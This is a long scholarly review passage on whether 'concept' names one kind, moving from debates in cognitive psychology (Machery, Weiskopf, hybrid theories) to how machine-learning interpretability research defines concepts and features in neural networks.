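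Weiskopf concludes that people have a range of representational tools and tend to use one that suits the task. He thinks this is normal in cognition. For instance, Stanislas Dehaene proposes that people represent numbers in three ways (as positions on a rough mental line, as words and as Arabic numerals) and use each for different tasks.

These experiments are a problem for the view that all categorization relies on prototypes. But they don't show that people retrieve different concepts on different occasions. A hybridist could say that the two displays in Whittlesea's experiment led people to retrieve different parts of one concept.

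### Singularity and uniformity

Weiskopf separates two assumptions that theorists often make together. The singularity assumption is that there is exactly one concept of each category that people can think about. The uniformity assumption is that all concepts belong to a single psychological kind. Someone can accept either assumption without the other, so there are four possible positions:

| | Uniformity: all concepts are of one kind | No uniformity: concepts are of several kinds |
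|---|---|---|
| **Singularity: one concept per category** | Traditional prototype theory. To have the concept of a mother is to have the right mother prototype, and all other concepts are prototypes too. | Domain theories. There is one concept of a bear and one of a chair, but concepts of natural things have a different structure from concepts of artifacts. |
| **No singularity: several concepts per category** | A looser prototype theory. All concepts are prototypes, but one mother prototype gives most weight to biological relatedness and another to care. | Weiskopf's pluralism. One person has a cat prototype, cat exemplars and a causal model of cats, and each is a concept of cats. |

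Psychologists have often assumed, without stating it, that all concepts are of one kind. A standard objection to the theory that concepts are mental images is that nobody can form an image of justice. This shows that not all concepts are images, but some still could be if concepts are of several kinds.

To illustrate pluralism, Weiskopf imagines a woman named Amira. She remembers many individual cats and knows what cats are typically like. She also believes that what makes something a cat has to do with its insides and origins, and that purring depends on happiness. All of this is in her long-term memory. When she brings part of it into working memory, which holds the little she is thinking about at the moment, that part is one of her cat concepts.

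This description makes it hard to say how many cat concepts Amira has. If a concept is whatever portion she retrieves, she may have a slightly different one on nearly every occasion. But Weiskopf also writes that people store concepts in long-term memory and retrieve them from there. If so, she has a handful of lasting concepts, and his view is closer to Machery's.

### Why several kinds could still be one kind

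Weiskopf and Machery disagree most about what follows from this variety. Weiskopf argues that concepts are a kind just as animals are, even though octopuses, roundworms and people differ greatly. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that he can't show this just by pointing out that all concepts fill the role, since he used the role to define them. He therefore looks for processes that treat different kinds of concepts alike.

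One is logical inference: anyone who thinks that Sophie is a black cat can infer that she is a cat, whether they think of cats through a prototype, an exemplar or a causal model. It would be odd to posit a separate process for each.

People may also use more than one kind of knowledge when they combine concepts. They think of wooden spoons as large, although neither spoons nor wooden things are typically large, perhaps because they remember particular wooden spoons. They also think that a Harvard graduate who becomes a carpenter is probably not materialistic, perhaps because they have an informal theory of why people choose their jobs. Costello and Keane's computer model of this process represents each concept as a set of attributes with values, and uses both stored examples and theoretical knowledge to fill in the new features.

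Weiskopf also argues that people acquire different kinds of concepts in overlapping ways. They may form a prototype by generalizing from exemplars, but they can also learn a prototype or an ideal from what someone tells them. He thinks some mechanism in long-term memory must link all of Amira's cat concepts so that she can recognize that they are about the same animals. He calls these connections "identity links" and suggests that they form when people compare representations and match up their features, but he admits this is speculative.

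The example of combination is the most convincing, because the definition doesn't imply that people draw on remembered spoons to understand "wooden spoon". Machery concedes that people seem to combine concepts of all kinds in a single process. The inference about Sophie is weaker evidence, since it follows largely from thoughts having parts that can recombine, which Weiskopf built into the role. The argument from memory may apply to more than concepts. People also store and retrieve memories of last year's holiday, so a general fact about long-term memory wouldn't show that concepts in particular are a kind.

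Weiskopf's account therefore supports only a few generalizations, while Machery requires a natural kind to support many. Weiskopf also has to give up the phrase "the concept of a cat", because when Amira and her neighbor both think about cats, they may have nothing in common except the animals they are thinking about.

### Dividing concepts by their tasks

Pluralists can divide concepts in ways other than into prototypes, exemplars and theories. Weiskopf discusses a 2006 critique of Machery's earlier work in which Gualtiero Piccinini and Sam Scott proposed two other divisions. They argued that concepts with words attached probably differ in form from those without, because people need special representations to understand language and draw inferences. They also separated concepts that people apply by judging similarity from those they apply in some other way, which include logical and mathematical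 concepts and ad hoc concepts made up for a particular occasion, such as things to sell at a garage sale.

Some evidence suggests that concepts with words are special. Malt and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of Chinese, Spanish and English to sort the same objects. The groups differed when they sorted by name, but sorted in essentially the same way by similarity.

Weiskopf doubts that the divisions are as neat as Piccinini and Scott suggest. Some members of a category seem more typical than others whether or not the category has a name. The distinction based on similarity also groups prototypes, exemplars and ideals together, although they contain different information. Barsalou's work on ideals suggests that people do apply ad hoc concepts by judging similarity to an ideal.

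Piccinini and Scott also point out that even if several kinds of representation explain categorization, inference and language, it takes a further argument to show that they don't all belong to some broader kind. Weiskopf adopts this point.

### Parts of a single concept

Hybridists keep the singularity assumption. They agree that Amira has prototype-like, exemplar-like and theory-like information about cats, but say it all belongs to one concept.

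The earliest hybrids had two parts. In Smith, Shoben and Rips's 1974 model, a concept is a list of features, some of which are more defining than others. To decide whether a penguin is a bird, a person first compares all the features of penguins with all the features of birds. If the result is clear enough, the person answers immediately. Otherwise, the person compares only the defining features.

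Weiskopf objects that hybrids include either too little or too much. A hybrid of a definition and a prototype leaves out remembered individuals and causal knowledge, and there is little evidence that people have definitions for most categories. A hybrid that covered every experimental result would be too large for working memory, and the experiments usually show effects of only some of what a person knows. Hybridists can reply that people retrieve only the parts they need, but Weiskopf thinks their view would then hardly differ from pluralism.

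Vicente and Martínez Manrique, in *The big concepts paper*, reply that the limit on working memory affects pluralists as well. If Amira has a stored cat prototype, she probably uses only the features relevant at the moment. If the whole stored prototype can still be a concept, so can a stored hybrid. This answers the objection about size well, but they accept that a hybridist has to explain what the unselected parts contribute, since otherwise there would be no reason to group them with the rest.

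They propose that representations belong to the same concept when they meet three conditions, which together they call "functional stable coactivation":

- The same stimulus activates them together, even if the person goes on to use only some of them.
- What it activates has some function in the task, even if it isn't responsible for the main effect.
- The pattern stays much the same across different tasks that involve the category.

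This makes hybridism testable. If hybridists are right, reading a sentence about a barking dog should also activate the reader's knowledge of what makes something a dog. That knowledge should affect how the reader understands the sentence, and it should become active in other tasks about dogs. Vicente and Martínez Manrique leave it to experimenters to find out how close in time the activations must be.

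Some of Machery's own evidence partly fits. Weisberg and colleagues found activity in brain areas for tool movement, which looks like coactivation, but this doesn't show that the movement information helped with a task about shapes.

Taylor and Vosgerau (2019), in *The Explanatory Role of Concepts*, suggest measuring how long people take to switch between kinds of information. Their example is a sentence about whether Linda can afford to keep her dog, which mentions chew toys and then licence fees. They connect the chew toys with the dog prototype and the licence fees with theory-like knowledge about dogs. If the prototype and the theory-like knowledge are separate concepts, readers should need extra time to process the licence fees. If there is no delay, both pieces of information probably belong to one representation.

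A result like this would count against pluralists who think context selects one concept at a time. It would be weaker evidence against Machery, because he thinks prototypes and theories both come to mind by default. On his view, the word "dog" could have activated both before the reader reached the licence fees.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, readers slow down to resolve the ambiguity of a word with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", but not of a word with related meanings, such as "school", which can refer to a building or an institution. Hybridists would expect this if the related meanings are parts of one concept. But the two meanings of "school" aren't a prototype and a theory, so this evidence supports hybridism only by analogy.

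Machery's main objection is that prototypes, exemplars and theories fail his coordination test because they can lead to conflicting judgments. Vicente and Martínez Manrique respond that the parts of a concept have to work together in some way but needn't agree. Their example is a coffee-stained paperback of *Madame Bovary*, which is a nice book as a novel but not as a physical copy. Most theorists would still say there is only one concept of a book, with two aspects. The same could be true of the tomato in Machery's experiment.

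The example shows that conflicting answers don't prove there are two concepts, but it leaves open whether there is only one, since Machery could say that "book" also expresses two. He has since granted that his coordination test may fail, but he still asks hybridists to explain what makes something part of a concept. Functional stable coactivation is an answer to that request.

This answer requires hybridists to give up the idea that whole concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. Amira's thought that a cat is on the roof contains, at most, a small part of what hybridists call her concept of a cat. Hybridists also need to explain how the parts of a concept work together. Martínez Manrique (2020), in *Abstract Concepts, Language and Hybridism*, considers research on abstract concepts and finds that accounts with several kinds of representation are the most plausible, but that they still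 have trouble explaining how the representations combine.

### Several mixed concepts of one thing

Rice (2016), in *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids*, combines pluralism with hybridism. He thinks people have several concepts of the same category, each typically linking several types of information. Someone looking for a ball at Yankee Stadium draws on different knowledge from a parent looking for a child's soccer ball before practice. Either may use a mixture of typical features, memories of particular balls and causal knowledge.

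If people mix the information before they use it, they don't need one categorization process for prototypes and another for theories. Rice argues that Machery's evidence fits this simpler arrangement just as well. He also doubts that people could store the three types of information separately, since they may abstract prototypes from exemplars and fit both into their theories.

Rice rejects default knowledge too. He grants that some facts may come to mind in every context, as the smell seems to when people think of skunks. But it doesn't follow that a whole prototype comes to mind each time. This is a fair criticism of how Machery uses Barsalou's skunk experiment, which tested individual properties. Rice adds that any rule about how often something must come to mind to count as part of a concept would be arbitrary.

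Rice's view fits the evidence of flexibility well, but it makes concepts hard to count. There is no obvious limit to the number of contexts in which people think about balls, and it is unclear when a new mixture of information counts as a new concept. Rice agrees with Machery that concepts don't form a natural kind, and his paper is not mainly a defense of the word "concept". He says little about whether psychologists should drop the term.

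### Löhr's reply to Machery

In *Are concepts a natural kind?*, Löhr (2023) defends the word "concept" by attacking two of the assumptions behind Machery's argument. One is that concepts consist only of default information. Machery restricts them this way because it explains why people behave consistently and because psychologists use the word that way. Löhr answers that people can behave consistently without a fixed body of default information, as long as some facts (such as that dogs bark) are available in most contexts. He also points out that several leading psychologists, including Barsalou and Rosch, now prefer a more flexible notion. He would define a concept as a body of information that underlies higher cognition, and leave it to experiments to show how stable such bodies are.

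The other assumption is that psychologists should sort concepts into kinds by the type of content they have and the type of process that uses them. Löhr thinks neither explains the effects that psychologists study. He imagines someone who wrongly believes that apples are never yellow. If this belief doesn't come to mind when the person categorizes apples, they can still do so normally. A belief about what is typical of apples helps only if it comes to mind when the person sees one. Löhr concludes that the effects depend on how memory makes some information available in a given context and suppresses the rest. He calls this organization "functional integration" and thinks it could be what all concepts have in common.

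Löhr is right that knowledge can't affect a judgment unless it is available. But its content surely matters too, since knowing that apples are round helps people recognize apples, while knowing that bananas are curved does not. His examples also do little to show that the type of process is unimportant. In the first section's moth example, an observer with the same eight moths in mind could assign the new moth to species B by comparing it with the averages, or to species A by comparing it with each remembered moth. The available knowledge is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

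His argument from deliberation is stronger. Most experiments on categorization ask for fairly quick answers, but psychologists also need to explain what people conclude after thinking. Someone may call a tomato a vegetable in the supermarket and a fruit in a biology class. On reflection, they can see that both ideas are about the same thing and decide that tomatoes are really fruit that shops put with the vegetables. But nobody who thinks about gold and water will merge them into one category without new evidence. Löhr takes this to show that a person's ideas about tomatoes are connected in memory in a way that their ideas about gold and water are not.

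Pluralists can explain equally well why people keep different categories, such as gold and water, apart. Weiskopf would say that identity links connect a person's several tomato concepts but don't connect gold with water. Löhr's account also risks joining too much together, because he suggests that deliberation could be long and even include discussion with other people. In a standard philosophical example, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats, ancient Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus without realizing that both referred to the same planet. If enough investigation and debate would have led them to connect the two, Löhr needs to explain why they didn't have a single concept all along. He could reply that they lacked evidence, not time to think, but that distinction becomes less clear as deliberation gets longer.

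Löhr accepts that the answer may vary. If someone's ideas about tomatoes turned out not to be integrated, he would say that person has two or more concepts of a tomato. He claims only that Machery has given no good reason to drop the word, not that concepts are definitely a natural kind. To defend even this claim, he has to give up the idea that a concept is a stable package that psychologists can identify from quick judgments alone.

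### Concepts as abilities

A functional account can also be quite abstract. Someone could grant that prototypes, exemplars and theories are a mixed group, but treat them as different ways of implementing one broad kind. That kind would not help much in predicting how a person will categorize a particular animal, so psychologists would still need the narrower terms for that.

In the chapter "Concepts" of *Cognitive Ontology*, Khalidi (2023) identifies a concept partly by what it enables a person to do and partly by its causal history. Suppose someone learned the word "apple" in the normal way but believes that apples are brown and starchy and grow underground, and can't tell them from potatoes. People would hesitate to say that this person has the concept of an apple, despite having learned the word normally. But someone can have a concept without knowing everything about the things it applies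 to. Developmental psychologists credit three-month-olds with the concepts of cause, cost and goal because babies that age look longer at someone who pursues a goal inefficiently. Khalidi thinks this makes sense, since babies live in the same world as adults and are learning to think about it in the same terms.

Khalidi argues that researchers who study prototypes and those who favor theories are investigating different things. Prototype researchers usually ask for quick judgments and study what happens when a concept becomes active. Researchers who favor theories want to know which concepts people have, so they more often tell people a story, let them think and ask them to justify their answers. For example, someone may react to a branch moving in the wind as if it were alive, and then realize that it isn't an animal. The quick reaction may contribute to the considered judgment, but Khalidi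 doesn't think it is part of the concept of being alive.

He connects these lines of research with the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. In his view, theory research concerns what having a concept lets people do, prototype research concerns the procedure they follow, and brain imaging concerns the physical processes involved. Each may have its own subject matter, so he suggests using separate labels for what all three groups of researchers call "concepts".

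The division between fast and slow methods isn't so clean. Participants in Luhmann's study, for instance, used causal knowledge in fast judgments. In *Concepts*, a commentary on Khalidi's work, McCaffrey is less willing to separate concepts from the brain. He points out that concepts could have stable neural correlates even if different brain regions are active on different occasions, because different pieces of tissue may belong to the same type.

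The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that concepts are mental representations as the default position in cognitive science. Khalidi agrees that concepts represent things, but he says they are abilities, not objects located in the head or anywhere else. He accepts that in some borderline cases nothing settles whether a person has a given concept. He keeps the word "concept" for these abilities, but he partly agrees with Machery. He says that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as concepts in general, and that it may be best to rename at least one of the things psychologists now call concepts.

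### Disagreements about the mind and about counting

Taylor and Vosgerau, who defend none of these accounts, doubt that psychologists can choose between them by asking which one explains the most. They argue that eliminativists, pluralists and hybridists start with different ideas of what needs explaining. Eliminativists see several abilities to categorize, each of which needs its own explanation. Pluralists see one general ability that people exercise in different ways, while hybridists think that all categorization involves a single kind of representation. Each group can point to explanations that suit its own description of the problem.

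This helps explain why the debate has lasted so long, but Taylor and Vosgerau may exaggerate how deep the disagreement is. They expect eliminativists to dismiss evidence about timing as irrelevant, though they acknowledge that Machery never says so. He predicts that people will be slower when two processes give conflicting answers, so he can hardly object to timing evidence in principle.

Several of the disagreements are about the mind, and experiments could help settle them. Machery says people have default bodies of information, Rice denies this, and Löhr leaves the question open. Machery and Rice also disagree about whether people use prototypes and theories in separate processes. Weiskopf thinks people tend to retrieve only the representation that suits the task, whereas Vicente and Martínez Manrique expect the others to become active as well.

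Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same findings. Suppose the word "cat" always activates Amira's cat prototype, her memories of individual cats and her theory of cats. All three affect her answers, and they sometimes lead her to conflicting judgments that she can't rank. She has one concept of a cat by the coactivation criterion and at least two by Machery's coordination test. The two sides would be using different rules for counting concepts, and neither would be mistaken about Amira.

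Agreeing on how to count concepts wouldn't settle whether to keep the word. Löhr notes that someone could believe in hybrid concepts and still think they are too varied to be a natural kind. Weiskopf counts several concepts where a hybridist counts one, but still keeps the word.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says hybridism is more common than the view that each structure is a separate concept, though this is one entry's judgment and not a survey result. The entry recommends a slightly different view, which distinguishes a concept from the information that goes with it. On this view, Amira would have one concept of a cat, as hybridists say, but her prototype and her theory would be things she knows about cats, not parts of the concept.

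## The case for one definition of "concept" in interpretability

Interpretability researchers often don't say what they mean by "concept", unlike the philosophers and psychologists who disagree about how many cat concepts Amira has. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers claim to extract "human-understandable concepts" from networks without stating what a concept is. They think this is typical of research on explaining AI models, which has produced many methods without settling what the methods are for.

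To check, they had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31 percent of the papers were about concept-based explanations, including SAEs, and 77 percent proposed a new method. Only 11 percent formally defined any goal of explanation. These figures are rough, since the researchers agreed with only 88 percent of the 25 answers they checked. The 11 percent figure covers papers on all kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how many papers about concepts define "concept".

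A shared definition would make results easier to compare. Suppose one team reports that a probe detects praise in a model's activations, and another reports that its SAE has no element for praise. Unless both teams mean the same thing by "concept", nobody can tell whether they disagree. With a shared definition, researchers could also build a benchmark that tests both methods on the same task, or prove a theorem that covers both.

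Moshkovitz and colleagues point to counterfactual explanations as a good example. A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to an input that would alter the model's prediction, so anyone can check whether a proposed explanation qualifies. But they want each paper to define its own goal for a particular use and audience, and don't ask the whole field to adopt one definition, so different papers could define "concept" differently. Supporting a single definition requires an example that is useful and covers many methods.

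### Concepts as functions on inputs

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts without reference to neural networks. In it, a concept is a function that assigns every possible input a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means the concept is absent and 1 means it is present. For example, the concept of praise might assign 1 to a rave review, 0 to a complaint and 0.6 to a lukewarm recommendation.

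To connect concepts with a network, they divide the network in two at some layer. The first part turns an input into an activation, and the second turns the activation into a prediction. A "concept extractor" then converts the activation into a number from 0 to 1, in two steps:

concept value = activation function(probe(activation))

They use "probe" a little more broadly than most researchers do. Their probe computes a representation of the concept, which can be a single number, a vector or a map of where the concept appears in an image. The activation function turns that representation into the final number.

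The first section's probe for favorable reviews fits this pattern. It gave a review with the activation (2, 6) a score of 10, above the cutoff of 8.5. In the new terms, the probe outputs 10 − 8.5 = 1.5. An activation function that outputs 1 for positive numbers and 0 for the rest turns this into 1, while the smoother logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), turns it into about 0.82.

Several well-known methods have the same form:

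- **Concept activation vectors.** In a 2018 method known as TCAV, the user supplies images with and without some property, such as redness, and trains a linear probe to separate them. The activation function is the simple cutoff at zero. The user can then test how sensitive the network's predictions are to the probe's direction.
- **Concept bottleneck models.** In the simplest version, the network has already computed a number from 0 to 1 for each concept. The probe picks out one of these numbers, and the activation function leaves it unchanged. In a variant called a concept embedding model, each concept has a whole vector, and the rest of the network can use information in the vector that the final number leaves out.
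- **Prototype networks.** These classify an image by how well it matches a set of learned prototypes. Two of them, ProtoTree and PIP-Net, score the presence of each prototype in the image, so they work like bottleneck models. A third, ProtoPNet, uses similarity scores, which Kůr and colleagues treat as representations of the concepts.

The definition works best when the researcher already has a concept in mind. It fits SAEs less neatly, because the probe for a dictionary element computes how active the element is, and that number can be well above 1. SAEs don't come with an activation function to convert it, and neither do the other four methods for discovering concepts that Kůr and colleagues list. For an activity of 3.2, a researcher could count the concept as fully present or divide 3.2 by the highest activity recorded. These choices produce different functions, and therefore different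 concepts.

### A theorem about reconstruction

The main benefit of the framework is a theorem about methods that, like SAEs, come with a decoder. The probes together form an encoder, which turns an activation into a set of concept representations. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them. Kůr and colleagues define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over many inputs:

- **Reconstruction error** is the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
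- **Fidelity error** is the difference between the network's normal output and its output when the later layers run on the rebuilt activation.
- **Model completeness error** is the smallest error that any function could achieve in predicting the network's output from the concept representations alone.

They prove that

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is a limit on how much the later layers can magnify a difference between two activations.

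The first inequality holds because running the decoder and then the later layers is one way to predict the output from the concept representations, and the best way can't be worse. The second holds because the original and rebuilt activations pass through the same later layers, so their outputs can differ by at most L times the distance between the activations.

For example, suppose the later layers compute a rating by doubling the first number in the activation and adding the second. An activation of (2, 6) then gives a rating of 10, and L is √5, or about 2.24. If the decoder returns (2, 5), the reconstruction error is 1, and the rating falls to 9, so the fidelity error is also 1. A mistake of the same size would have produced a fidelity error of 2.24 only if it had been along the direction (2, 1), to which the rating is most sensitive. If the decoder makes the same mistake on every review,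 a function that adds 1 to the rating will always recover the original, and the model completeness error will be zero.

The theorem gives researchers a reason to care about reconstruction. If an SAE reconstructs activations accurately and L is small, its elements must contain nearly all the information that determines the network's output, no matter how researchers trained the SAE.

Kůr and colleagues also measured how close the errors were to the limit. They extracted sets of 5, 25 and 50 concepts from ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five methods, including an SAE. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth slightly earlier, largely because most of the decoder's mistakes were in directions that hardly affect the output. They then looked for better ways to predict the output from the concept representations, but these reduced the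 error by at most about 9 percent.

The framework also helps measure how much each concept contributes to a prediction. Suppose a review has a value of 2 for praise and 3 for good service. If the rating is 1 + praise + service, adding praise to an empty review raises the rating by 2, and removing praise from the full review lowers it by 2. But if the rating is 1 + praise × service, adding praise to an empty review changes nothing, while removing it from the full review lowers the rating from 7 to 1. Kůr and colleagues prove that three common rules for measuring contributions agree whenever the concepts combine as in the first formula. For cases like the second, they prove only a limit on the error, and on ResNet-50 this limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

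Exact definitions also reveal when researchers use one word for two quantities. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues measured the "completeness" of a set of concepts by how well the set predicts the correct labels. Kůr and colleagues measure it by how well the set predicts the network's own outputs. If a network mistakes a sarcastic review for praise, a set of concepts that reproduces the mistake scores well on the newer measure but badly on the older one.

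### What a thin definition can and can't do

The function definition excludes very little. A function that assigns 1 to every review with an even number of letters and 0 to the rest counts as a concept, and so does a function that assigns 0.5 to everything. Researchers would have little interest in finding either one in a network.

This definition also leaves out differences that matter in the psychological debate. In the first section's moth example, the prototype model, the exemplar model and the theory of parentage can each assign every moth a number from 0 to 1 for membership in species B. If all three assigned the same numbers, they would be one concept under this definition, but Machery would count three because they consist of different information.

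The theorem doesn't help narrow the definition, because its proof never uses the definition. The theorem holds for any encoder and decoder, whether or not an activation function turns the results into numbers from 0 to 1. An encoder that copies the activation has no reconstruction error, so it is perfectly complete, but it explains nothing. A researcher could also take an SAE that rebuilds activations perfectly and scramble its elements into meaningless mixtures. The guarantee would be just as strong, as long as the decoder could undo the scrambling. TCAV fits the definition but has no decoder, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

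The definition is therefore closer to a notation than to a discovery about networks. Probes, bottleneck models and SAEs can all assign numbers to inputs, but we learn nothing about neural networks from that. Machery makes a similar point about psychology, where the properties used to pick out concepts aren't findings about concepts.

Machery also distinguishes his definition of "concept" from a theory of concepts, which should describe what kind of information concepts contain, which processes use them, what form they take, where they are in the brain and how people acquire them. The equivalent for a network would presumably describe the form of its concepts, which layers contain them, how later layers use them and how training produces them. Defining a concept as a function from inputs to numbers doesn't specify any of this.

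An exact definition doesn't answer the eliminativist's objection either. As *Review of Machery, ‘Doing Without Concepts’* explains, a scientific eliminativist accepts that "concept" picks out a class of things, but denies that it is the kind of class that matters to an empirical science. In *Doing Without Concepts*, Machery says there is no evidence that the notion supports non-trivial scientific generalizations. The theorem is a useful generalization, but it is about encoders and decoders, and it would still be true if nobody called their outputs concepts.

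A unifier can reply that this is too high a standard for a definition. In probability theory, a random variable is essentially any function that assigns a number to each possible outcome. This includes many functions that nobody will care about, but mathematicians accept this breadth because it lets them prove theorems that cover every case. Researchers can add requirements when they need them. Kůr and colleagues claim only to offer a common formulation with guarantees, and they say that researchers must evaluate the meaning of the concepts separately.

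This is a good defense of the definition as a mathematical tool. It also shows which parts each method lacks, such as a decoder in TCAV. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model has the concept of praise needs a definition that rules out some candidates.

### Definitions that require an effect

Barez and colleagues get closer to this with two definitions. A concept is "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable across different instances or contexts. People need not have a word for it, so a network could have concepts that no human shares. A feature of a concept is a geometric structure in a model's activation space. Its activity must predict that the concept is present, and it must be causally relevant to whether the concept is present or expressed. Strengthening or suppressing the feature should therefore change behavior connected with the concept.

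Philosophers would say that the concept is the content (what the model represents) and the feature is the vehicle (what does the representing). Barez and colleagues allow the vehicle to be a direction, a curved surface or some other shape. They also warn that a concept may have several vehicles. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model toward or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, across several layers.

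The definition of a feature excludes a direction that a probe can read but that has no effect on the model. This is useful because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering by it. The definition of a concept is less helpful, because it requires concepts to be distinct without explaining how to tell one concept from two. Barez and colleagues need a way to tell, because they call a neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to, and affects behavior connected with, two distinct concepts. Suppose a neuron does this for both dogs and wolves. If these are two concepts, the neuron is polysemantic, but if the relevant concept is that of a canine, it may not be. Researchers who share this definition can therefore still disagree about how to count concepts, as the psychologists do.

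Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, defines what it takes for part of a model to represent a concept, but not "concept" itself, which he regards as a minefield and perhaps impossible to define. The part has to be active when the model receives instances of the concept, which he calls coactivation. It also has to play the concept's functional role, so that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's contribution to the prediction. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it.

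Freiesleben uses these conditions to question the popular idea that single units of a network represent human concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017) compared the regions of an image where a unit was most active with the regions that people had marked as showing a concept. The score was the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The study linked a unit to a concept if its score was above 0.04, and Freiesleben notes that even the best examples shown reached only about 0.3. In one network, the study linked as many as 37 units to airplanes.

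The low scores are a little less damning than they look, since two regions of equal size that each cover 46 percent of the other score only 0.3. But a threshold of 0.04 is very lenient, because equal-sized regions pass it if they overlap by about 8 percent.

The evidence about functional role comes from a 2018 follow-up study, in which removing units reduced accuracy on the affected classes by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little to the network's ability to recognize airplanes. This doesn't follow, because the units may compensate for one another, so that removing one does little but removing all of them does a lot. His conclusion about single units could still be right, because if the 37 units only matter together, the group represents airplanes and no single unit does. Either way,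 researchers can use his two conditions to decide which experiment to run.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes a similar set of three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property. For example, a researcher could copy the relevant information from a favorable review's activation into the model's activation for a complaint. If the activation represents praise, the model should then be more likely to treat the complaint as a favorable review.

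These definitions largely agree, and a unifier could combine them with the function definition. A concept would be a function on inputs. Part of a model would represent it if a researcher could read the function's values from that part, and if changing that part altered the model's behavior as one would expect from a change in those values. This definition would cover vectors, groups of units and curved surfaces, and it would exclude anything a probe detects but the model never uses.

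The phrase "in the way one would expect" is hard to apply to some concepts. Removing the concept of addition from a model should make it fail at sums, but the expected effect of removing the concept of praise is less obvious. The model might misjudge the ratings of reviews, stop writing compliments or lose the ability to explain what a compliment is. Someone who wants to monitor the model may care about the first effect, while someone who wants to change its writing may care about the second. Researchers who use the combined definition therefore have to specify the expected effect for each concept and purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues would probably approve, since they want definitions to depend on what an explanation is for, but a pluralist could say that specifying different effects produces different definitions.

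### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Some researchers also hope to find unity across models. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models that learn similar tasks independently tend to develop similar internal representations or algorithms. The related natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learning systems will arrive at the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful.

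Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this claim from a strong one. In the weak version, models come to use similar algorithms, though they may encode them differently. Patterns that recur across models of different sizes provide some support for this. In the strong version, the representations themselves become alike. The evidence for this comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity between models, and two studies from 2026 found those results fragile. Differences in design, training data or the course of training can lead models to different representations.

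Freiesleben thinks networks share some concepts with people. But noise too faint for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues attributed such errors to patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary images but that people don't use. If they are right, networks learn some human concepts and some that people don't use.

None of this shows whether all concepts are of one kind. Two networks could have the same concepts and still store some as summaries and others as remembered examples. Conversely, every concept in every network could be a direction, even if each network had directions for different things.

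The two questions are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "natural kind". When Freiesleben asks whether networks discover natural kinds, he means kinds of things in the world, such as the chemical elements. Machery asks whether concepts are themselves a natural kind. Gold could be a natural kind, and every network and every person could have a concept of it, even if those concepts had almost nothing in common besides being about gold.

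## The case for several definitions in interpretability

Pluralists about interpretability can start with what researchers already do. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed work from 2017 to July 2023 and found that researchers define "concept" in very different ways. They distinguish four types, which they illustrate with a network that identifies birds:

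- **Symbolic concepts** are attributes that people define in advance, such as having a beak. They generally require someone to label examples. TCAV and the original concept bottleneck model both use them.
- **Unsupervised concept bases** are clusters of similar samples, such as green birds. A method called ACE cuts images of one class into segments of several sizes and groups the segments whose activations are close together. It then uses TCAV to score how much each group matters to the prediction.
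- **Prototypes** are training images or parts of them, such as the hooked beak in a photograph of a parrot. ProtoPNet classifies a new image by comparing it with prototypes that the network's own weights encode.
- **Textual concepts** are phrases from a description of a class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". In a system called LaBO, a language model supplies the phrases, and the classifier uses numerical encodings of them.

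The word "prototype" is misleading here, because a particular training example, or part of one, is closer to what psychologists call an exemplar.

The word "feature", which many interpretability researchers prefer to "concept", is no clearer. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four things that researchers who study networks' mechanisms call features: individual neurons, directions in activation space, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and components of a circuit (a part of the network that accounts for some behavior). They think this reflects real disagreement about the level at which to study networks. They use the word for any subspace of the representation space, such as a line or a plane, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

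### Vehicle, content and method

These lists don't yet show that there are several kinds of concept, since researchers may be using different names for the same thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check. It points out that "feature" sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The direction is a vehicle and the sentiment is its content. Researchers can ask what contents a model has learned to represent or which vehicles represent them, and the answers may vary independently.

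All four of Poeta and colleagues' types of concept could have the same content. To find out whether a network uses hooked beaks, a researcher could label photographs of them or look for a cluster of them. A designer could instead build a network that stores an image patch of a hooked beak, or one that uses an encoding of the phrase "a hooked beak". Labeling and clustering are different ways of finding the concept, and the patch and the encoded phrase are different vehicles for it.

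Symbolic concepts are also represented in different ways. Bottleneck models use single neurons or groups of them, and TCAV uses a direction, which works only if a flat boundary separates examples of the concept from other examples. A later method, CAR, drops this requirement and represents the concept as a region of activation space. In some tests, CAR found strong associations between concepts and classes where TCAV found weak ones. "Concept Activation Regions" attributes this difference to CAR's more powerful classifier.

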